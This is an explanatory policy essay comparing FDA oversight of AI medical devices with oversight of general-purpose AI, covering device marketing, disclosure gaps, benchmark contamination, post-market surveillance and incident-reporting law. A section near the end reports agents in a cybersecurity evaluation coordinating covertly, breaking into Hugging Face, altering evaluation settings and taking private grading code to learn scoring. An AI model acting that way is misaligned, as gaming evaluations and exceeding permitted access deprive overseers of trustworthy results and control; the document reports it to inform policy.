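In 2016 the Second Circuit held, in a case about a muscle-relaxant drug, that claims in line with an FDA label generally cannot be false advertising. The pregnancy-test ruling seemed to conflict with this, so the court explained the difference that December. It said courts should defer to the FDA on a product's medical effects but can judge for themselves whether the public will misunderstand an advertisement. By that reasoning, a CAD company's approved sensitivity figure would be hard to challenge in court, but a slogan that led hospitals to misread the figure would be easier to challenge.

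### How AI devices are advertised

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, compared the marketing of AI devices with their 510(k) summaries and found "significant discrepancy" between them. The review did not suggest that companies were deliberately selling unsafe products, and it called for more uniform marketing rules.

The researchers had to pick devices by hand because the FDA's website offered no keyword search of the summaries, so their result doesn't reliably estimate how common the problem is. They also struggled to get some of the marketing, because many companies would provide it only to potential buyers who asked for a demonstration. Exaggeration may be more common in those private conversations than on a public website, and neither regulators nor competitors can easily check what is said there.

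A claim that doesn't match the device's 510(k) summary may still be supported. The company writes the summary itself, and evidence for the claim could be in the confidential part of the application.

### Weak validation or weak disclosure

This uncertainty affects nearly all research on the public summaries. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a 2025 paper by Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, separates how rigorously a company tested its device from how much the public can learn about the tests. Its abstract argues that critics sometimes infer weak testing when the problem may only be limited transparency. Carey, in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, notes that Diab and Lotter drew partly on their own experience of developing FDA-cleared devices. This experience gives them knowledge that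 outsiders lack, but also a possible reason to think well of the process.

A lot is missing from the public documents on AI-enabled medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined these documents for 691 devices that the FDA authorised from 1995 to 2023.

| Detail | Share of devices with it in public documents |
|---|---|
| Type of study | 53.3% |
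| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Whether data collection was prospective or retrospective | 44.1% |
| Study sites | 18.4% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 4.5% |

Some devices, such as software that only sharpens an image, may not have needed a clinical study. But for devices that detect disease, weak disclosure can often explain an omission. In research by Khunte and colleagues, only 51.6% of summaries specified the reference standard, according to AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*. Sensitivity can't be calculated without a reference standard, so if the FDA cleared a device on the basis of its sensitivity, the company must have had one. The FDA discloses little more than the companies do, and its public list omits most of the information in the applications, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

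Other gaps in the documents probably do reflect weaker testing. Of the 305 devices whose documents describe how the company collected its data, 252 relied only on retrospective data. The 386 devices whose documents omit this could have had prospective studies, but a company that had paid for one would usually want its customers to know.

The evidence of weak validation is strongest for patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues searched well beyond the FDA's summaries, so the brevity of those summaries can't explain why they found patient-outcome results for only three devices. The paper notes that the 510(k) route doesn't require prospective evidence of clinical benefit. The search would have missed many unpublished reader studies, however, so it is little help in judging how well companies measured accuracy.

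The available studies therefore show weak disclosure of accuracy tests and weak validation of benefits to patients. It is still unclear whether the undisclosed tests were any good. The FDA's letter to Harrison.ai suggests that reviewers often found faults in them and asked for corrections, but the public can't see what changed.

Researchers who rely only on FDA summaries can easily confuse weak disclosure with weak validation. For example, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used the summaries to decide which devices had no clinical validation, so its "none" group may include devices with studies that the summaries left out. The distinction matters because publishing existing results would fix weak disclosure at little cost, while weak validation requires new studies.

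### Benchmark scores and system cards

Developers of general-purpose AI also advertise the results of their own tests, often as benchmark scores. Their system cards contain no authorised statement of use, so nobody can check an advertisement against one, as the FDA did with SPD's commercial.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can stop measuring what people think it measures. It tests whether a model can fix real software faults from 12 public projects, and scores each fix with hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. Developers then widely used the scores to advertise new models, and OpenAI used them to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework.

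In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For instance, some tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected fixes that worked. Such flaws are equivalent to errors in the reference standard, like a biopsy report that calls a cancer benign.

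If a model couldn't legitimately pass any of those 82 problems, its score could not exceed about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

The other problem was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test problems or answers. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of problems or their original solutions, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

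The flawed tests lowered the models' scores while contamination raised them, and OpenAI did not estimate the net effect. The models may still have been good at programming, but when a customer compared two models a few points apart, the gap could have reflected how much of the test each had seen.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this about a benchmark it had helped create. Independent researchers agree there is a problem, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "flawed". But the scores had appeared in announcements for 18 months, and no rule required anyone to audit them or correct old advertisements.

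### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

AI developers have to obey the general law against deceptive advertising. Under the FTC's rules, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, but it doesn't have to show anyone the evidence in advance. The agency usually investigates only after customers have relied on the claim.

The FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the subpoenas covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026),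 citing Curi's source, adds that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and also asked for marketing materials. Investigators could use the marketing materials and the safety documents to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency has not announced that either company broke the law.

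Even if the inquiry finds deception, and although the FTC can act against a false statement about safety, deception law gives a developer little reason to run a test and publish an unwelcome result. A cautious legal department might even prefer vague promises. Device review avoids this weakness. To sell M-Vu, VuCOMP had to claim a specific use and support that claim.

### Which device practices could carry over

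A company that builds a single-purpose product on a general-purpose model could publish a fixed statement of use, and a regulator could hold the company's advertising to that statement. The developer of the underlying model could at least state which version it had tested, with which tools and safeguards, and which uses it had not tested. The Clearblue statement is a useful example because it made plain to customers what the test could not do.

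However, if a regulator approved such statements, courts might protect companies from legal challenges to them. ThinPrep's approved wording protected Cytyc from a challenge to the trials behind it. A regulator should therefore approve only claims it has properly checked, and keep the wording narrow enough that a benchmark result is not presented as a promise about performance in practice.

Developers could start planning their tests in advance almost immediately. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of scoring higher on any of 20 benchmarks. Either one will lead on at least five benchmarks more than 99% of the time, and its developer can report only those five. Naming the benchmarks, prompts and number of attempts before testing would prevent this selective reporting. It would work best if the developer gave the plan to an outsider, since otherwise customers couldn't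 tell whether the plan had changed.

Held-out test cases are harder to arrange. OpenAI wants more privately written benchmarks, and Giger's proposal for an independent institute to keep common CAD test sets could work for AI models too. But a tester can run a CAD program on its own computer, while many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the developer receives every question the tester asks. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but a careful tester would also replace them regularly. The sets would have to be fairly large, because a score of 80% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

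The easiest improvement would be a standard public summary with compulsory fields. Without such fields, more than half of the summaries for AI devices omit the sample size. For a general-purpose model, the fields could include the exact version, who ran each test, how many attempts the model had, what the developer did to check for contamination, and any planned test whose results are missing. A regulator or auditor would also need access to the full records, because some answers could still be false.

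## How problems are found after release

A CAD device can work badly in a particular hospital, or become less accurate years after installation, even if its maker tested it honestly and described it accurately. In the United States, information about such problems comes from five main sources.

| Source | Who supplies the information | What triggers it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint files | Users complain, and the manufacturer keeps the records | Somebody alleges a fault | Faults that users don't notice or don't mention |
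| Adverse-event reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, plus anyone who volunteers | A death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions | Errors that look like normal performance |
| Recalls | Usually the manufacturer | The company or the FDA decides that a product needs correcting or removing | Faults nobody has found, and faults a company fixes in an ordinary update |
| Ordered studies | The manufacturer | A condition of approval or a later FDA order | Devices without such an order |
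| Registries | Hospitals that join | Routine data collection | Hospitals that don't join, and errors that the radiologist shares |

### Complaints, reports and recalls

A manufacturer must keep a file of complaints and decide which ones need investigating and which it must report to the FDA. The agency normally sees the file only when it inspects the company. A new quality-system regulation took effect on February 2, 2026 (American College of Radiology, 2026), but the company is still responsible for handling complaints.

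*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main reporting rules. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if it has to act quickly to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors and patients may report any problem they choose.

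The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 the FDA said that it would replace MAUDE that May with a single system that also covers drugs, vaccines and food. One system should be easier to search, but it doesn't change what companies have to report or make them report on time. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of medical devices in general. The study found that the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that this had led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

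Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. A recall can be a software correction or a warning to users, so the device may stay in the hospital. If a company corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it has to tell the FDA within ten working days.

The FDA can also order a study. It can seldom make one a condition of approval, because most CAD devices now use the 510(k) route. But it can order surveillance of a class II device if, for instance, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

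### What the counts show

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but in its own breakdown the four most-reported product types account for only 82%.

Hardly any of the reports concern CAD. The FDA sorts devices by product code, and Harrison.ai's petition covered six codes for CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt devices. Only one of these, a code for triage software, appears in the breakdown, and it has two reports. The data exclude products with premarket approval, including most older mammography software. Even so, it's hard to believe that products under the other five codes never contributed to a serious mistake.

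The reports that do exist are often hard to use. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32% have no date. The number of reports is also a poor guide to how dangerous a device is. The file includes two deaths, but both reports indicated no link to the device. By contrast, a remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

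*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, all involving 36 of 691 devices. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports in which 16% described actual harm. The review notes that reports like these can't reliably show how often harm occurs.

Recalls are also uncommon. The benefit-risk study found that companies had recalled 40 of its 691 devices, some more than once, for 113 recalls in all. Most of these involved software, with problems such as flipped images, lost scans and wrong radiation doses. The study lists low sensitivity as the reason for just one software recall. Low sensitivity is the fault that matters most in a CAD device, and it's much harder to notice than a flipped image.

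*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* counted 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, though this may overstate how concentrated recalls are in the first year, since many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. In an analysis that allowed for this, about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.5% a year over the next two. Early recalls may mean that premarket testing missed faults, but they may also mean that companies watch new products closely.

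*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found neither a matching adverse-event report in MAUDE nor a safety notice in 18 European countries. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. But if the figure is roughly right, about half of the recalls began with something other than a public report, such as a private complaint or the manufacturer's own tests.

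Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware gives a product more ways to fail, and a jammed lock or a flat battery is obvious to the person using it. The low figure for software may partly reflect faults that users didn't notice.

Ren and colleagues also estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher risk of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Recalls are too few and depend too much on who notices a fault to show which kinds of premarket evidence work best.

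### Why a missed cancer seldom becomes a report

Suppose a mammogram contains a small cancer, the software leaves it unmarked and the radiologist clears the exam. Nobody knows yet that anything has gone wrong. If a doctor diagnoses the cancer 14 months later, somebody has to retrieve the old images, decide whether the cancer was visible and find out what the software marked. Even then, a program with a sensitivity of 85% is expected to miss 15 of every 100 cancers, so one miss doesn't mean it malfunctioned.

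Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If a program gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease, it may be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but no report about a single patient would reveal that.

Reports also don't include the number of times hospitals have used the device, so ten reports could come from 10,000 scans or from 10 million.

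To detect a decline in accuracy, a hospital has to count cancers, and it needs a lot of them. Suppose a program's sensitivity was 85% and has fallen to 80%. The number of cancers needed is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)]² ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the decline. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, it takes 86,000 exams to include 430 cancers. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would need more than eight and a half years to do that many, plus about another year for the last missed cancers to be found. Over that time, the software would miss about 22 more cancers than it would have at its old sensitivity.

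The calculation also assumes that the clinic knows the original sensitivity was exactly 85%. If the clinic had to estimate that figure from an earlier period of the same length, it would need about 905 cancers in each period, or 362,000 exams across the two periods.

Fifty clinics of this size could together collect 430 cancers in about nine weeks, although they would still have to wait for follow-up. This speed is the best argument for pooling data. But a problem that affected only one clinic's scanner would disappear in the average, so somebody would also have to compare the clinics.

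### The cytology workload alert

Laboratory inspections uncovered a problem with a sentence or two in the instructions for approved CAD devices that help read Pap smears.

Under a 1988 federal law, a cytotechnologist may screen no more than 100 slides by hand in a working day of at least eight hours. The ThinPrep Imaging System made screening faster because most slides required viewing only 22 fields. The FDA approved it in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day. A similar system, FocalPoint GS, followed five years later with a limit of 170, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010).

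*Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012), by an FDA scientist, explains where these numbers came from. During the approval trials, the companies recorded how many slides each cytotechnologist read and how many hours it took. They left out short days and readers whose accuracy had dropped. To set the daily maximum, which was not meant as a target, they multiplied an hourly rate near the top of the range by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

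Review time also depended on the slide. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides looked suspicious enough to need a full manual review after the fields of view had been examined. From this, the FDA calculated that reviewing the fields alone took about 1.35 minutes, and reviewing the fields and then the full slide took about 6.15 minutes. But the label's instructions were to count every slide once, however long it took.

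| Slides needing full review | Daily limit on the old label | Limit implied by the trial's timings | Limit under the FDA's 2010 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 262 | 167 |
| 22% | 200 | 200 | 139 |
| 50% | 200 | 128 | 100 |

If half of a laboratory's slides needed full review, a cytotechnologist could read 200 slides a day without exceeding the label's limit. At the trial's pace, that would have taken 12.5 hours. A cytotechnologist who read them in eight hours would have had about a third less time per slide than in the trial.

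Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that enforces the limits, noticed that laboratories were counting slides differently. The agency asked the FDA to clarify the rule in August 2009, and the FDA issued an alert on July 27, 2010, seven years after it approved the ThinPrep system. The FDA warned that exceeding the limit "jeopardizes the ability of device users to detect precancerous and cancerous lesions". Laboratories now had to count a slide as a half if a person looked only at the fields of view, and as one and a half if it also needed a full review. The total could not exceed 100. The FDA also made the manufacturers correct their labels and write to their customers.

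Adverse-event reports probably wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the machines were working as designed and laboratories often didn't realise they were over the limit. Robert Bredt, an inspector for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch someone screening too many slides. When he found a case himself, the staff were completely surprised.

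The alert made the counting consistent but didn't show that the new limit was safe. In 2012 a group representing cytology societies still wanted the limits reassessed based on how workload affects sensitivity (CETC, 2012). By 2016 the government had timed 102 cytotechnologists at work, and Gutierrez (2016) proposed in *Cytology Workload Issues* that the imaging system calculate each person's limit from their recent pace. That would be fairer than one limit for everybody, but a person's speed doesn't show how many abnormal cells they miss.

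### Registries and the FDA's request for comment

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It wanted to know which measures and data hospitals rely on, how they monitor devices, what prompts them to investigate, and how users' behaviour affects the results.

The American College of Radiology (2025) replied that December with a detailed account of Assess-AI, its national registry. Participating hospitals send the software's output, the radiologist's final report and details of the exam, such as the type of scanner, but not the images. The registry records which version of the software was running and how often its output agrees with the report. A hospital can then compare its results with national figures and look into any change. Because the registry collects routine exams as well as failures, it has the total number of exams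 needed to calculate a failure rate, which MAUDE lacks.

The registry's main weakness is its reference standard. For most purposes, it treats the radiologist's report as the right answer, so a cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss counts as agreement. Suppose a clinic sees 50 women with cancer. The software misses ten cancers and the radiologist misses ten, including six that the software also missed. The radiologist's reports mention 40 cancers, of which the software found 36, so the registry would show a sensitivity of 90%, although the software found only 40 of the 50 cancers, or 80%.

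The error could grow if radiologists came to trust the software too much. They would miss more of the cancers that the software misses, so the rate of agreement would rise even as care got worse. The College plans to let the registry draw on patients' electronic health records. Linking the registry to later cancer diagnoses would largely fix the problem, although the results would take a year or more to arrive.

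Because monitoring is unpaid work, a voluntary registry will probably attract large, well-run hospitals first. A small clinic with old scanners, where software may be more likely to fail, has less reason to join. The College wants the FDA to count participation towards manufacturers' own surveillance duties, which would give companies a reason to help pay for the monitoring.

The FDA refused to accept manufacturers' post-market plans in place of premarket review, and has since taken some steps of its own. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. In November, the head of ECRI said that the FDA had given the nonprofit a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to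 track how AI* (2026). He was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3.

ECRI had already extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors that August (ECRI, 2026). The network may pick up mistakes that don't meet the legal definition of a malfunction, but someone still has to notice them.

### Incident reports for general-purpose AI

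Developers of general-purpose AI now have some reporting duties too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those that sign it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report "critical safety incidents".

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
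|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A voluntary way to meet a binding duty | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First deadline | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
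| Main triggers | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights or property, serious cybersecurity breaches, and disruption of critical infrastructure | Injury or death after the theft of a model or a loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Much the same as California's |

The state laws focus on extreme events. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot gave thousands of people slightly wrong advice about their medicines, its developer would probably not have to report anything under that law. The European code covers more of the harms that fall between a nuisance and a catastrophe.

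Device law captures near misses better than SB 53 does. A device manufacturer has to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. The closest provision in SB 53 covers only deceptive models, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI rule modelled on the one for device malfunctions would let regulators learn from more failures before anyone got hurt.

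The public will also see less than it does in MAUDE. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. There are good reasons to keep the details of a security flaw secret while people can still exploit it. But outside researchers found the gaps in device reporting by reading individual reports, and they won't be able to read California's.

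### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

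OpenAI has also said that on July 19 five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in his newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

It isn't clear that SB 53 required a report. No injuries were reported, so the best fit is the provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That provision excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. An evaluation of hacking is meant to elicit hacking, but presumably not an attack on another company. The European code seems to fit better, because it requires developers to report breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. However, the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August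 2, after the break-in.

METR's report contains far more information than a typical MAUDE entry, including how many agents took part, how they coordinated and their apparent motive. But METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so an investigation like this depends on the company's cooperation. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question staff under oath. But it began four months after the attack, the court may keep evidence secret, and a company facing damages has good reason to volunteer as little as possible. The Federal Trade Commission can also subpoena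 such records, but only as part of a consumer protection inquiry. The FDA can inspect a device manufacturer's complaint files without accusing it of anything, and no American agency has an equivalent routine power over AI developers.

### Central logs and their limits

AI developers have a big advantage over most device makers. A CAD program often runs on a hospital's computers, and its manufacturer may never learn what the program marked or what the radiologist did about it. A chatbot usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can record every request and answer. If someone discovers a way around a safeguard, the developer can search past conversations for it without waiting for a complaint, count how many people used it, and change the model for everybody at once. It can also calculate how common the problem is, because it knows the total number of conversations.

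Searching for rare events still produces many false alarms. If a model gave decisive help with a catastrophe once in every ten million conversations, as in the earlier example, a developer that scanned a billion conversations would have 100 cases to find. A detector that caught 90% of those cases and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless conversations would produce 90 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Staff would read more than 1,100 flagged conversations for each real case they found.

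Those conversations may include medical problems, business plans and confessions. Some business customers pay for services that keep no record of their requests. A developer can reduce the intrusion by letting software do the first search, deleting most records after a short period and limiting which staff can read the rest. But each of these measures makes it harder to reconstruct an incident discovered months later. It seems a reasonable compromise to keep records longer only when the software has flagged something dangerous, although this would lose evidence of harms nobody thought to look for.

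Logs also record what a model wrote but not what happened next. A person who asks about a virus may be a student or an attacker, much as an unmarked mammogram may or may not contain a cancer. To learn the outcome, the developer needs information from hospitals, the police or users.

Open-weight models may have no central log. Anyone who downloads the model can run it privately, and the developer can't withdraw or correct those copies. Surveillance then has to rely on victims, security companies and the businesses that rent out computing power, and it is likely to miss many incidents.

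Where logs exist, the developer controls them. It decides what to record, how hard to look for problems and which ones are serious enough to report, and it may be sued over what it finds. Device manufacturers have the same conflict of interest over complaints, which is why the FDA's power to inspect matters. A comparable rule for AI would require developers to preserve their records after a suspected incident and would let an independent investigator examine them without the company's permission, under strict privacy limits.
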